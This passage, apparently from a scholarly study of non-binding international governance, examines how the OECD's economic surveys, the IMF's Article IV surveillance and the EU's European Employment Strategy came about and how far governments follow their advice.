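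Schäfer (2004), in *A New Form of Governance*, reconstructed the procedure from 30 interviews with staff of international organisations and national ministries. A former New Zealand official who first took part in a review in 1990 gave a mostly consistent account from the reviewed country's side in a blog post, Croaking Cassandra's *The OECD reviews New Zealand today* (2015).

The reviewed government can influence the survey before anyone starts writing, because OECD staff negotiate the special topics with it. The topics for New Zealand in 2015 were how to manage the next economic upswing and how to make growth more inclusive. The former official thought the first was chosen with New Zealand in mind and the second came from the OECD's wider agenda.

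The staff then send a detailed questionnaire and visit the country to gather information from ministries, the central bank, employers, unions and researchers. They write a draft, and about three months later they return to discuss it with senior officials. The government can correct mistakes and learns which criticisms are coming. No officials from other countries go on these visits, so until this point the "peer" review mainly involves the secretariat and the government under review.

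All members receive the draft about four weeks before the committee's hearing. Two countries serve as lead examiners, as Chile and Korea did for New Zealand in 2015. The reviewed government explains where it disagrees, the examiners question it, and then anyone may join in. Schäfer's interviewees described the tone as diplomatic but the criticism as real. The former official remembers that some discussions were interesting and others listless, and that some delegations raised their favourite subject whether or not it was relevant. The hearing lasts up to a day, and then the chair sums up.

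The chair's summing-up limits what the staff and the reviewed government can change afterwards. The staff have to drop a recommendation if the chair says that the committee does not support it, and the government has little chance of substantially changing a point that the chair does not mention. The government therefore comes to the hearing mainly to influence the summing-up.

The real bargaining starts the next day, when the national delegation and the OECD's staff go through the draft line by line. They concentrate on the executive summary and the twenty or so pages of assessment and recommendations, because few people read further. This always took New Zealand a full day. The former official heard of countries that argued over wording for several days and then brought in their finance ministers to pressure the staff. Some objections concerned economic analysis, but others amounted to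 saying that a point would be politically inconvenient at home. In 1990, one of New Zealand's priorities was to remove every reference to its reforms as "experiments".

All members must then approve the revised text. Schäfer sees this as a safeguard, since other governments can object if the staff have conceded too much. *Economic surveys*, the OECD's current description of the process, also says that the final text does not simply accommodate the reviewed country. But the reviewed country is on the committee too, so it must also consent. In the former official's experience, a government could usually remove, or at least heavily qualify, anything it strongly disagreed with and cared strongly about. Other members had reason to be lenient because they would be reviewed too.

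Not every OECD review involves this degree of influence. *Harder governance built on soft foundations* (Lehtonen 2020) compares the economic surveys with the OECD's environmental reviews. Officials from other countries join the environmental missions, and the environmental committee can to some extent impose recommendations without the reviewed country's full consent. But eight or nine years may pass between environmental reviews, which weakens them because many of the responsible policymakers have moved on by then. Lehtonen spent nine years as a delegate to the environmental committee, so he knew its reviews better than the economic surveys.

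Governments may use their influence to toughen a survey as well as to soften it. Officials may ask for a stronger recommendation on something they already want to do, so that they can cite the OECD in arguments at home. In New Zealand, according to the former official, the central bank liked to see references to an overvalued exchange rate, and the government liked praise for its budget cuts. A strict recommendation is therefore not necessarily evidence of outside pressure.

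Finally, the OECD publishes the survey and presents it at a press conference. In the next survey, it checks what the government did about the recommendations. Outsiders can use these progress reports too. In *Time to take action on OECD recommendations*, written for a New Zealand think tank, Hartwich (2015) found the annex on past recommendations far more interesting than the housing passages that the media had picked up.

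### How peer pressure should work

In Pagani's analysis, peer review can create peer pressure. This depends on several conditions, which Edwards (2013), in *Can economic surveillance make a difference*, takes from Pagani's work. Members must share the values by which they judge each other, be similarly committed, trust one another to supply accurate data, and regard the organisation as credible. If these conditions hold, a government should feel uncomfortable defending a poor record to colleagues whose opinion it respects. Publication adds to the discomfort by giving journalists and opposition parties the same criticisms.

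In *Peer reviews*, Conzelmann (2023) distinguishes this pressure from collective learning, in which governments compare results and copy what works. Both could happen in the same meeting, but officials are more likely to admit mistakes in private, while public pressure requires somebody to publish them. Lehtonen found this tension in the environmental reviews. Delegates from countries such as Canada and the Netherlands wanted blunter language that the press would notice, while those who resisted it were mostly from southern Europe. Sending a minister to the hearing raised its profile but could make the other delegates more reluctant to ask awkward questions.

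Lehtonen interviewed forty people involved in the environmental and economic reviews. He concludes that any influence the reviews have comes from governments' fear of losing face before like-minded peers, and that much of this influence does not depend on press coverage. Other research he cites found that peer pressure works best on countries that lag behind. The pressure is uneven, though, because reviewers are often blunter with small countries than with large ones. Drawing on work by Carraro and colleagues, Lehtonen also warns that governments may dismiss a review they see as the product of distant experts who ignore politics. The economic surveys are vulnerable to such dismissal because the secretariat does most of the drafting.

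The best direct evidence on participants' views comes from the OECD's bribery reviews. Jongen (2021), in *Peer review and compliance with international anticorruption norms*, used 74 survey responses and 17 interviews. Participants reported both pressure and learning, but the reviews had a more limited effect on whether states complied, and political will at home was crucial. The economic surveys have no binding convention behind them, so pressure would presumably achieve less there, although nobody seems to have asked both groups of officials the same questions.

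### Whether governments follow the advice

Edwards and a group of students made one of the few attempts to count how many of the OECD's recommendations governments adopt. They took the two most recent surveys of 24 OECD countries and used the OECD's own progress tables to check what had happened to 1,680 recommendations. These ranged from higher alcohol duties in Austria to shorter compulsory training for French hairdressers. Governments had adopted 52% of them and were considering another 28%. Portugal had adopted the largest share, at 75%, and Slovakia the smallest, at 25%.

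The 52% is a generous count because it includes any official change in the spirit of a recommendation, even a partial one. It also doesn't measure how many of these reforms governments would have made anyway, the problem Downs and colleagues raised about treaties. Some were probably already planned, since the reviewed government helps edit the recommendations and sometimes requests them.

Edwards recognises that he cannot observe what would have happened without the OECD, and tries to get around this by studying countries in economic crisis. He expected these countries to follow less advice, because reform should be hardest for them, but they adopted 60% of recommendations, compared with 51% elsewhere. Greece's rate rose from 46% before its crisis to 62% during it, and Hungary's from 59% to 73%. Edwards takes this as a sign that the reviews had an effect.

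This inference has a serious problem. Edwards counted a country as being in crisis if it had an IMF programme, and he notes that borrowers can lose further instalments of an IMF loan if they fail to carry out austerity. If the IMF and the OECD recommended similar reforms, the IMF's money could explain the whole difference. Like the German crisis of 1950, the Greek and Hungarian figures may show that governments pay more attention to reviewers when they need a loan.

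Other researchers have been more sceptical. Schäfer cites Armingeon and Beyeler's *The OECD and European Welfare States* (2004) as casting doubt on whether the organisation effectively influences national policies. Lehtonen, citing Armingeon's work and his own earlier studies, reports that the reviews had little direct impact. He thinks they matter more indirectly, by spreading shared ideas among officials and shaping which problems governments discuss. Conzelmann suggests that critics may overlook such effects. These effects are plausible but very hard to test, because officials could have picked up the same ideas from universities or from each other.

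The OECD's 2021 evaluation is more favourable. Members rated the impact of their own surveys as "high to very high", and policymakers in selected countries said in interviews that they used them. The OECD concedes that it can rarely separate a survey's effect from other influences on policy. The ratings also come from governments that help write the surveys and have reason to like them. The ratings are therefore better evidence that governments find the reviews useful than that the reviews change policy.

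The OECD has also tracked reform over time through its *Going for Growth* reports, which set a few reform priorities for each country. It calculated the share of its recommendations on which governments had passed or implemented a reform. Announcements did not count, but a trivial reform counted as much as a major one. In *Going for Growth 2019* (2019), the OECD reported that the pace of reform had peaked just after the global financial crisis and then returned to its earlier level. *Foundations for Growth and Competitiveness* (2026) replaced the series in April 2026, according to *New OECD growth framework abandons inequality* (2026) by TUAC, the unions' advisory committee to the OECD. In the new report, the OECD says that reform has been slowing among its members for more than a decade.

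The OECD reviewed its members regularly throughout these years, so the reviews are unlikely to have caused the peak or the decline. Reform might have slowed even more without them. But if peer pressure were a strong influence on economic policy, a decade of decline would be surprising.

### Motives in 1960 and afterwards

The governments' negotiating positions in 1960 provide some evidence against the problem-solving explanation. Binding options were available, including the existing Code of Liberalisation, which West Germany wanted to keep. Switzerland and Sweden wanted an organisation with real authority. The governments that were most ambitious for the OECD were happy to keep the reviews, but they also wanted more binding commitments than they got.

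France's position fits the deadlock explanation best. It resisted binding obligations in the OECD only a few years after signing the Treaty of Rome, which gave a commission and a court far more authority over it than Switzerland or Sweden was proposing. France evidently objected to binding trade rules that would interfere with the customs union and preserve British influence, rather than to being bound in general. The same reasoning applies to the other Community members that opposed giving the new organisation trade powers.

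The United States is harder to classify. It wanted the OECD to look into discriminatory trade practices, many of them other countries', while avoiding any obligation that infringed its sovereignty. This looks more like a desire for discretion. The best test would be whether Washington would have signed a binding text that matched its existing policies, but Schäfer does not report this.

In 2004 Schäfer concluded that governments choose voluntary procedures mainly to protect their own powers, but in 2006 he argued for deadlock as the explanation. Both explanations could be true of 1960, because the Americans and the French could have supported the same weak organisation for different reasons.

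Deadlock is a less convincing explanation of why the reviews are still soft. The quarrel between the Six and the Seven faded as Britain and Denmark joined the Community in 1973 and other EFTA members followed. If disagreement had been the only obstacle, OECD members could then have made the recommendations binding, or at least stopped the reviewed country from negotiating the text. They did neither. The desire for discretion probably explains much of this, since finance ministries fought over single phrases for decades and almost certainly noticed that they liked being able to do so.

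But binding rules have also become less suitable as the surveys have broadened. In 1961 the surveys dealt mostly with macroeconomic policy, where one country's decisions could quickly affect its neighbours' trade and payments. They now cover housing, education, health and many other subjects that mainly concern the country itself. Other governments have little reason to demand a treaty on, for example, how long France trains its hairdressers, and the OECD's economists may well be wrong about it. Even a government that takes reform seriously can reasonably choose a non-binding review for this kind of advice.

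## The IMF's surveillance of its members

A country's exchange rate also concerns other countries, because its currency can fall only if others rise against it. For about twenty-five years after the Second World War, each IMF member declared a fixed value for its currency under a treaty, called its par value, and had to consult the Fund before changing it. The Fund's present form of surveillance began after this rule broke down and governments could not agree on a replacement.

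### Why fixed exchange rates collapsed

Governments designed the system at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944. In practice most of them fixed their currencies against the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce.

If all countries but one balance their international payments, the last country's payments must balance too, so one country can leave the adjusting to others. Schäfer explains that the United States was that country. Other governments could change their exchange rates, budgets or interest rates, but by the 1960s they disliked all three options. Devaluation made imports more expensive and damaged a government's credibility. Budget cuts put people out of work in deficit countries, and surplus countries, already importing inflation, did not want to spend more. Low interest rates increasingly drove money abroad. Schäfer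 counts only 15 changes of par value among the OEEC countries between 1948 and 1967, with none for several years after 1961.

American deficits left foreigners holding more dollars than the United States had gold to redeem, and American inflation rose during the Vietnam War. President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold in August 1971. Governments agreed on new fixed rates that December, but by March 1973 the main currencies were floating, so their prices moved with the market.

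Some of the Fund's largest members were now openly breaking its central rule. France had resented the dollar's privileges since de Gaulle's presidency and wanted to return to fixed but adjustable rates. Many European governments agreed, as long as the duty to adjust applied to the United States too. The American government wanted more flexibility.

### From the rejected draft to Rambouillet

The United States had favored strict rules before it came to oppose them. In 1972 it proposed that a large change in a country's reserves should create a presumption that the country must adjust its policies, with penalties if it refused. European governments disliked making adjustment so automatic. A committee of twenty members negotiated until 1974, then gave up on reaching a reform soon, partly because the jump in oil prices had made any set of fixed exchange rates look unrealistic.

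On 14 March 1975 the IMF's staff presented a new draft of Article IV, the part of the Fund's treaty that deals with exchange rates. The draft kept fixed rates as the goal but allowed floating in special circumstances. It also let currencies move further from their par values and let governments change those values before a crisis forced them to. France and the United States rejected the draft. The French government considered floating "wrong and dangerous", while the Americans did not want floating treated as an exception to a rule.

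French and American treasury officials worked out a compromise that autumn. The leaders of France, West Germany, Britain, Italy, Japan and the United States endorsed it in November at the château of Rambouillet, near Paris. France had asked for a "system of stable exchange rates", and the final text called for a "stable system of exchange rates". The French wording would have required stable rates, while the final wording allowed a currency to float freely as long as the system was stable. The negotiators did not define what made a system stable.

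The compromise let a member tie its currency to another currency, a group of currencies or the Fund's own reserve unit, or choose any other arrangement except a tie to gold. France got a clause that let the Fund bring back par values, but only with 85% of the votes. The United States held more than 15%, so it could block this.

The negotiators gave the Fund the job of judging whether members' policies were compatible with a stable system. It was to exercise "firm surveillance" over exchange-rate policies. James Boughton, the IMF's historian, whom Schäfer quotes, concluded from the record that the Fund's governors did not agree on what the phrase meant and had adopted it "as a substitute for agreement" on a more precise reform. American officials thought surveillance would discourage governments from holding exchange rates against market pressure, while French officials thought it would encourage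 economic policies that kept exchange rates steady. Both expected to work out the principles gradually.

The governors approved the change in April 1976 as part of the Second Amendment to the Fund's treaty, which came into force in April 1978.

### A duty to consult, but not to obey

Article IV consultations are a treaty duty. A member must give the Fund the information it needs for surveillance and must consult when the Fund asks. It must also avoid manipulating exchange rates to gain an unfair competitive advantage. Its duties on domestic economic policy are looser and do not oblige it to follow the Fund's advice.

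In 2013 the Fund censured Argentina over inaccurate official data on inflation and output. It was the first such censure of any member. Members have a treaty duty to report these data correctly, but they do not break the treaty merely by ignoring the Fund's recommendations.

The ban on manipulation is also binding, but it has been hard to apply. In 1977 the Fund adopted principles for judging exchange-rate policies, which treated prolonged, large-scale intervention in one direction as a warning sign. But once members could choose any exchange arrangement, the Fund had no simple way to tell whether a government was deliberately holding its currency down. In the thirty years before it replaced these principles, it held only two special consultations under them, with Sweden in 1982 and South Korea in 1987.

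Stable exchange rates no longer showed that a country's domestic policies were sound. According to Schäfer, the Fund therefore broadened its surveillance until it was thoroughly examining national economic policy. It gained no power to enforce its recommendations on these additional subjects.

### How a consultation works

The Fund had held regular consultations with many members since the 1950s, mainly about their restrictions on payments, so governments were extending a familiar practice, as they had at the OECD in 1960. Consultations are normally annual, although some countries are on a longer cycle. In the year to April 2026 the Fund completed 138 "country health checks", a figure that includes some related work, according to *$40 billion in financing to 18 countries* (2026), a report by the Emirates news agency WAM. Some of the 191 members therefore had none that year.

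The process starts in Washington, where the economists responsible for a country write a "mission brief" with their general assessment. Other departments check that the brief fits the Fund's overall policy. Schäfer notes that the team begins to form its position at this stage, before anyone travels.

About two weeks later, four or five staff visit the country for a week or two. They meet officials from the ministries and the central bank, as well as employers, unions and academics. The Fund used to send a questionnaire in advance, as the OECD does, but the team now gathers the information during the visit. One of Schäfer's interviewees described much of the work as "getting the numbers right". At the end, the team presents a concluding statement with its recommendations, usually to the finance minister and the head of the central bank. These officials respond, and the team has to report any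 disagreements.

Back in Washington, the staff write a full report, which other departments and the Fund's management clear before it goes to the 25 directors of the Executive Board. Some directors, such as the American and Chinese ones, represent a single country, and others represent a group. The director for the country under review usually circulates a statement of the government's view. The directors then discuss the report, and the chair sums up their opinions. They can conclude an uncontroversial case without meeting.

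Other governments take part mainly at the Board stage, through their directors. The reviewed government has less control over the text than it would at the OECD, because IMF staff sign their own report and the Board's assessment is separate. But governments can argue with the staff during their visit, and large ones have other ways to influence the Fund.

The Fund kept these reports confidential for decades. It began issuing public notices about consultations in 1997 and publishing full staff reports, as a trial, in 1999. Since 2004 it has presumed that members will agree to publication, but they can still refuse. A government may ask the staff to correct factual errors or delete material that could disturb markets, but it is not supposed to have criticism removed merely for being embarrassing.

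The Fund normally also summarises the consultation in a press release. In September 2026, for example, the IMF (2026) credited Algeria's reforms with supporting strong growth but warned that large deficits had depleted the country's fiscal buffers.

### The dispute with China

China held its currency at about 8.3 to the dollar from the mid-1990s until July 2005 and then let it rise slowly. Many American politicians and economists thought China was keeping the currency too cheap to help its exporters. In 2005 a senior US Treasury official publicly complained that the IMF seemed to be neglecting exchange rates, its most basic responsibility.

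In June 2007 the Executive Board replaced the 1977 principles. Under those, the Fund could accuse a member of manipulation only if the member had intended to gain an unfair advantage or to prevent an adjustment in its balance of payments, and intentions are hard to prove. Under the new decision, members should also avoid exchange-rate policies that cause external instability, whatever their purpose. One sign of this instability was a "fundamental misalignment" of the exchange rate.

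China opposed the decision because its officials thought the Fund was singling out developing countries' exchange rates while paying too little attention to the countries that issued the main reserve currencies. Staff who applied the new test to China would probably have had to call its currency fundamentally misaligned, which the Chinese government would not accept. The Board completed a consultation with China in 2006 and did not complete another until July 2009. By then the Fund had told its staff that they no longer needed to use the label.

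The 2007 decision made surveillance more precise but provided no way to deal with a large member that refused to cooperate. China had a treaty duty to consult, but the Fund preferred a delay of almost three years to a formal confrontation. The Fund did not have to give up its economic analysis, however. Mühleisen (2026), a former IMF official, writes in *The IMF’s policy advice needs a louder voice* that the staff report for the 2026 consultation estimated that China's currency was potentially undervalued by 12% to 21%, and that staff attributed part of China's external imbalance to "unwarranted industrial policy". China could evidently tolerate such a judgement once it no longer carried a quasi-legal label.

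### The 2012 decision and the 2026 review

Until 2012, a consultation dealt mainly with a country's own stability. In July of that year, the Board adopted the Integrated Surveillance Decision, which requires staff to also examine spillovers, the effects of a country's policies on other economies. If a large country's budget or interest rates could seriously disrupt the world economy, the Fund can raise the matter in the consultation and suggest other policies.

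Mühleisen writes that the decision significantly strengthened surveillance and obliges the Fund to speak up about such effects. The decision did strengthen the staff's duties, but the Board stated expressly that it did not expand members' obligations. A government whose policies keep its own economy stable does not have to change them for the sake of other countries.

| Decision | What it asked of members | What it asked of the Fund |
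|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Avoid manipulation, counter disorderly currency markets and consider other members' interests | Watch for signs such as prolonged one-way intervention |
| 2007 | Also avoid exchange-rate policies that cause external instability | Judge whether exchange rates are fundamentally misaligned |
| 2012 | Nothing new that is binding | Examine spillovers to other countries |

The Fund also reviews its whole system of surveillance every few years. The latest review follows criticism from the United States, the Fund's largest shareholder, as the Bretton Woods Committee notes. The US treasury secretary complained in 2025 that the Fund spent too much time on climate change, gender and social issues. In *2026 Comprehensive Surveillance Review*, a notice to civil society groups, the IMF promised to set priorities for the next five to ten years and a method for deciding when to take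 up new subjects. At present, staff always cover exchange rates, budgets, monetary policy and the financial sector. They may cover another subject if it is "macrocritical", meaning that it significantly affects a country's balance of payments or domestic stability.

Members disagree about these priorities. In June 2026 the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office published a study of the Fund's climate work. The Bretton Woods Project, which is critical of the Fund, describes the directors' response in *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026). A few questioned whether climate had crowded out the core mandate, but most wanted continued support for the work.

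Mühleisen wants the Fund to use its findings more candidly by estimating the spillovers from large economies and citing the results in its main global reports. He also suggests regularly surveying staff on whether their messages survive internal clearance. The 2026 report on the United States called American tariffs a "negative supply shock" and projected that government debt would reach 140% of GDP by 2031. According to Mühleisen, none of the findings he cites on China and the United States appeared in the managing director's main speech before the spring meetings, in the *World Economic Outlook* or in the ministers' communiqué.

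By October the managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was blunter, calling advanced economies, led by the United States, the "worst offenders" on debt (The Standard, *IMF chief warns energy shock, growing debt and AI risks threaten global*, 2026). She told ministers at the annual meetings in Bangkok on 17 October that the Fund was "updating and upgrading" its surveillance (WAM, *Global economy weathered latest shocks better than expected*, 2026).

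### What the Fund missed before the financial crisis

In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office published the most damaging assessment of the Fund's surveillance. The office reviewed country and global reports from 2004 to 2007 and interviewed and surveyed staff and officials. It found that the Fund had given few clear warnings of the coming financial crisis and had generally been optimistic. Staff had praised the American and British financial systems and recommended similar practices to other advanced countries.

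Iceland was a particularly bad case. Its banks' assets grew from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000% in 2007, yet the Fund's 2007 report described the country's medium-term prospects as "enviable". The banks collapsed the following year. Raghuram Rajan, then the Fund's chief economist, had warned in August 2005 that recent changes in finance had increased the risk of a catastrophic meltdown, but the evaluators found that his concerns had little influence on the country reviews.

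They blamed several things, including groupthink, weak links between departments, and a belief that markets in advanced economies would largely correct themselves. Staff also found it hard to contradict the authorities of the largest members, and some feared that strongly contrarian views could ruin their careers. Mühleisen cites these findings and a further 2014 study by the office as evidence that staff tend to soften their reviews of large economies.

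Political pressure probably explains only part of the failure. Many academics and private forecasters, who did not answer to the US Treasury, missed the crisis too. Fear of a powerful shareholder can hardly explain the Fund's optimism about Iceland, since Iceland is a tiny member.

The Fund responded by making one part of surveillance compulsory. It had offered detailed examinations of members' financial systems since 1999, but they were voluntary, and the United States did not complete one until 2010. In September 2010 the Board made them mandatory every five years for 25 jurisdictions with important financial sectors. Governments accepted a more binding duty to be inspected, as they had in 1978, but still had no duty to follow the resulting advice.

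### Whether the reports are even-handed

Fratzscher and Reynaud (2011), in *IMF surveillance and financial markets*, tested for political bias more systematically. They looked at how each government's borrowing costs, relative to those of a safe borrower, changed in response to the Fund's public notices on consultations with emerging economies. After allowing for economic conditions, they found that the Fund gave more favourable assessments to countries with more political influence in it and to countries that owed it a lot of money.

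The second result suggests that bias may not come only from powerful governments. If the Fund harshly criticises a country to which it has lent heavily, investors may leave, and the country may then struggle to repay. The Fund therefore has its own reason to be gentle. However, the statistics may not have captured everything the staff knew about these economies, so some influential countries may have deserved their better reviews.

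The Fund's members have heard the complaint. In April 2026 the chair of the ministers' committee that guides the Fund named "even-handedness" as one of the aims of the current review, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026).

### How far governments follow the advice

The Fund has much more influence over governments that borrow from it, since it can withhold the next instalment of a loan. But even borrowers often fail to carry out the policies they agreed to. Ivanova, Mayer and colleagues (2003), in *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?*, examined 170 loan programmes approved between 1992 and 2002 and found that more than 40% broke down permanently. That figure somewhat overstates how often borrowers defied the Fund, because a borrower whose economy recovers may stop needing the money.

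Countries that do not borrow face no such pressure. Schäfer concludes that surveillance has little effect on national policy where financial incentives are lacking. This matters because the largest advanced economies rarely need the Fund's money and do the most to shape the world economy. In October 2026 Georgieva saw no "decisive action" on debt in heavily indebted advanced economies, despite years of advice to reduce it. The Fund itself treats influence as a weak point. One of the three main objectives of the current review is "traction", which covers useful dialogue with governments, influence on policy and effective communication.

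As with the OECD's surveys, these figures cannot show what governments would have done anyway. The rates for borrowers and other countries are also not directly comparable, because borrowers agree on specific conditions during a crisis, while other governments receive general advice in ordinary years. Still, the difference in leverage is clear and matches the pattern at the European Payments Union.

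### Information for markets and the public

Defenders of surveillance argue that it can be useful even if finance ministers ignore it. Investors can use the reports to judge whether a government will repay its debts, and opposition parties and journalists can quote them. A government that dismisses the Fund's advice may then face higher borrowing costs or lose votes.

Some evidence supports the market part of this argument. In *Does Transparency Pay?*, Glennerster and Shin (2008) studied 23 emerging economies as they adopted the Fund's transparency reforms, which included publishing Article IV reports. The spread, or extra interest that investors demanded from these governments, fell by about 11% on average, which would reduce a spread of 4 percentage points to roughly 3.6. The reforms also included better economic data, so the reports may explain only part of the fall. Fratzscher and Reynaud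 likewise assume that markets pay attention to the Fund's assessments.

But lower borrowing costs reward a government for being open, whether or not it takes the Fund's advice. The reports also help investors only if they are right, and anyone who relied on the Fund's view of Iceland in 2007 would have been worse off. The reports are probably most useful on smaller economies that few private analysts follow. Investors in American government bonds have plenty of other sources, so publication is unlikely to make up for the Fund's lack of leverage over the United States.

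This benefit also does little to explain why governments created surveillance. The Fund did not publish its surveillance reports until about twenty years after the Second Amendment came into force, so negotiators in 1975 could hardly have chosen surveillance to inform bond markets.

### Motives from 1975 to 1978

The negotiations at the Fund support the deadlock explanation more strongly than those at the OECD. Binding options were available, including the existing rule on par values and the staff's draft of March 1975. France wanted a binding rule and accepted surveillance as second best. The United States rejected fixed rates, but only three years earlier it had proposed penalties for countries that refused to adjust. Washington mainly had surplus countries such as West Germany and Japan in mind, so the proposal does not prove that it would have accepted similar discipline for itself. But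 it suggests that the United States objected in 1975 to the content of the rule.

In the final text of Article IV, the same governments produced both hard and soft provisions at the same time. The text is therefore also useful evidence, because it avoids the problem of looking only at negotiations that ended in soft law. The governments made it binding to provide information and to consult, which both camps supported, but left open the choice of exchange rate, on which France and the United States disagreed. Domestic ratification does not explain this difference, since both kinds of provision were in one treaty amendment that the US Congress had to approve.

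The problem-solving explanation also has some merit. Governments had little recent experience of widespread floating, oil prices had just quadrupled, and both sides expected to develop the principles of surveillance over time. A detailed rule written in 1975 might well have been a bad one. But France and the United States each already had a firm view of which system they wanted, and the uncertainty mainly made it easier to postpone the argument.

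France and West Germany partly avoided this deadlock by making stricter arrangements with governments that shared their aims. From 1979 they limited movements between their currencies through the European Monetary System, and they later agreed by treaty to adopt a single currency. As the deadlock explanation would predict, governments that could agree on the substance moved to harder rules, while the Fund's wider membership did not.

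The Fund's advice is still non-binding. Governments' desire to keep their discretion explains the later decisions on surveillance better than deadlock over fixed exchange rates does, since few governments now want to restore the Bretton Woods system. China resisted the 2007 rule when staff were about to apply it to China, and in 2012 members extended surveillance to spillovers only on condition that this created no new obligations. Governments are more enthusiastic about strict surveillance of others. In October 2025 China called for stronger surveillance of the "spillover effects" of domestic policies, which the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's statement analysis Annual Meetings 2025* (2025) describes as a clear reference to American tariffs.

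## The European Employment Strategy and the Open Method of Coordination

European governments agreed by treaty to share a currency, but they made a much softer arrangement for employment. Under the European Employment Strategy, launched in 1997, members of the European Union agree on common guidelines, write national plans and review one another's progress. A government that ignores the guidelines faces no legal penalty. In 2000 the Union's leaders named this procedure the Open Method of Coordination, and within a few years they were using it in more than ten policy areas, including poverty, pensions and research.

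The Union normally makes law by the Community Method. The European Commission, its executive, proposes a law, ministers from the member states adopt it in the Council, often by majority vote, and the Court of Justice interprets it. Governments had kept most employment policy out of this system. *The European Employment Strategy* (Goetschy 1999) describes a committee of labour ministers, employers and unions that governments set up in 1970 to coordinate national policies. The committee achieved little, partly because the ministers themselves thought employment should remain a national matter.

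### From the Delors White Paper to Essen

Between 1990 and 1994 unemployment rose from 7.7% to 11.1% in the fifteen countries that belonged to the European Union or were about to join. Many voters thought European integration was partly to blame. In 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which set out the path to the single currency, and French voters only narrowly approved it. Countries that wanted to adopt the currency had to reduce their deficits, debts and inflation, which tended to raise unemployment in the short run.

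Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, responded in 1993 with a White Paper on growth, competitiveness and employment. It aimed to create 15 million jobs in five years and mobilise 600 billion ECU, the euro's predecessor. Finance ministers resisted the measures that needed substantial spending, and the Council rejected such a costly plan.

At Essen in December 1994, heads of government agreed on five aims that cost the Union very little: better training, more jobs from a given amount of growth, lower non-wage labour costs, more active help for the unemployed, and special measures for the groups that long-term unemployment hit hardest. They urged each country to turn the aims into a programme and report on it every year.

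The Commission and the governments were already arguing about sanctions and outside supervision. According to Schäfer, the governments most sceptical of a European employment policy fought for a non-binding text because they expected a binding one to let the Commission interfere in domestic policy. They also hoped a modest procedure would hold off more ambitious plans from the growing number of social democratic governments.

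### The elections of 1997

When governments started to renegotiate the Union's treaties in 1996, employment was not on the original agenda. Sweden, Finland and Austria, which had joined in 1995, wanted a chapter on it, as did Denmark, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The conservative governments of Britain, France and Germany opposed the idea until early 1997. Much of the eventual compromise came from Swedish proposals.

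A treaty change needs every member's consent, so a majority in favour was not enough. Labour won the British election on 1 May 1997 and the French left won on 1 June, which left Germany as the only large opponent two weeks before the final summit in Amsterdam. Chancellor Helmut Kohl could still have vetoed the employment chapter, but in Schäfer's account his government did not want to block the whole treaty over something it considered minor. It concentrated instead on limiting what the chapter could do.

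The new French government also had leverage over the Stability Pact, which set penalties for excessive budget deficits. Fischer and Tholoniat (2006), in *The European Employment Strategy in an enlarged EU*, recall that the French left had threatened during the campaign not to sign it. In office, it made its approval conditional on stronger European action on employment. It got a special summit on jobs that November and a Resolution on Growth and Employment, which the European Council, the meeting of the Union's leaders, adopted alongside the pact. Although the resolution, unlike the pact, was not mandatory, it helped social democrats who had to defend the single currency at home. *Innovations in EU Governance*, a Swedish research report, describes employment cooperation as a way for several governments to justify monetary union.

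Few of the chapter's supporters wanted to give the Union much power over employment. The British government had listed a new employment chapter among its aims for Amsterdam, according to an answer from the minister Andrew Smith (Hansard, 1997). But in another answer in July, Smith assured parliament that "primary responsibility" would stay with the member states (Hansard, 1997). Britain and Germany both refused to increase European spending on employment.

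Goetschy concludes that agreement was possible only if national policies kept the main role and the Union avoided large, expensive programmes. Some delegations wanted a promise of "full employment", but the treaty promises only "a high level" of employment. Eurofound's *Amsterdam summit agrees new draft Treaty* (1997) reports that the European Trade Union Confederation called the result "minimalist".

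### What governments refused at Luxembourg

The jobs summit met in Luxembourg in November 1997, before the new treaty was in force. Jean-Claude Juncker, the host and a Christian Democrat, persuaded the other leaders that they had to act. They adopted 19 guidelines under four headings: making people more employable, encouraging new businesses, helping firms and workers adapt, and promoting equal opportunities for women. Goetschy compares the guidelines with what the Commission and the Luxembourg presidency had proposed.

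| Subject | Proposal | What leaders adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | 65% of working-age people within five years | A significant increase, with no figure or date |
| Unemployment rate | 7% | No target |
| Unemployed people offered training | 25% | 20% |
| Gap between women's and men's unemployment | Halve it within five years | The general aim, with no figure |
| Young people leaving school early | A specific target | A substantial reduction, with no figure |

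Fischer and Tholoniat give the rejected employment target as 70% instead of 65%, but they agree that leaders rejected it.

Governments had a respectable reason to refuse a target for unemployment. They could follow every guideline and still miss it, because they did not control the world economy and, from 1999, those in the single currency would not control their interest rates either. They had much more control over how many unemployed people they trained, and leaders did accept some targets of this kind. These included offering training, work experience or other help to young people within six months of losing a job and to adults within a year. But even on these targets, Germany resisted the higher training figure, and Spain won more time for countries with very high unemployment. The difficulty of controlling outcomes therefore explains only some of the refusals.

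The summit did approve a 10 billion ECU action plan for the European Investment Bank to fund start-ups, and a further 450 million ECU towards loans for small and medium-sized firms. This was far less than the 600 billion that Delors had wanted to mobilise.

### The annual cycle and the Lisbon summit

The strategy ran on a yearly cycle until 2003, which Schäfer reconstructed from interviews. The Council adopted the guidelines in January. This required only a qualified majority, a weighted vote that no single country could block. Under the treaty, governments had to "take into account" the guidelines in their own policies. Each government then wrote a National Action Plan, ideally with employers and unions, and sent it to the Commission in May.

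In June the Employment Committee, made up of national and Commission officials, examined the plans. Every country asked and answered questions, but the committee spent less than an hour on each plan. The Commission meanwhile checked its facts with each government and drafted a Joint Employment Report, with about two to six recommendations per country. The committees discussed the report further, and the Council approved it in the autumn. The leaders discussed the results, the Council revised the guidelines if necessary, and the cycle started again.

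As with the IMF's consultations, governments were more strictly bound to take part than to change policy. The treaty required every government to report annually, and the Council could, by majority vote, address a critical recommendation to any of them. But it could not punish a government for ignoring the recommendation.

*Beyond the Community Method* (Schäfer 2004) uses data on party control to show that social democrats led eleven of the Union's fifteen governments by 1999. One of these social democrats, António Guterres of Portugal, hosted the Lisbon summit in March 2000, where leaders resolved to make the Union "the most competitive and dynamic knowledge-based economy in the world" by 2010. To help achieve this, they turned the employment procedure into a general method with guidelines and timetables, indicators for comparing countries, national targets, and regular monitoring and peer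 review.

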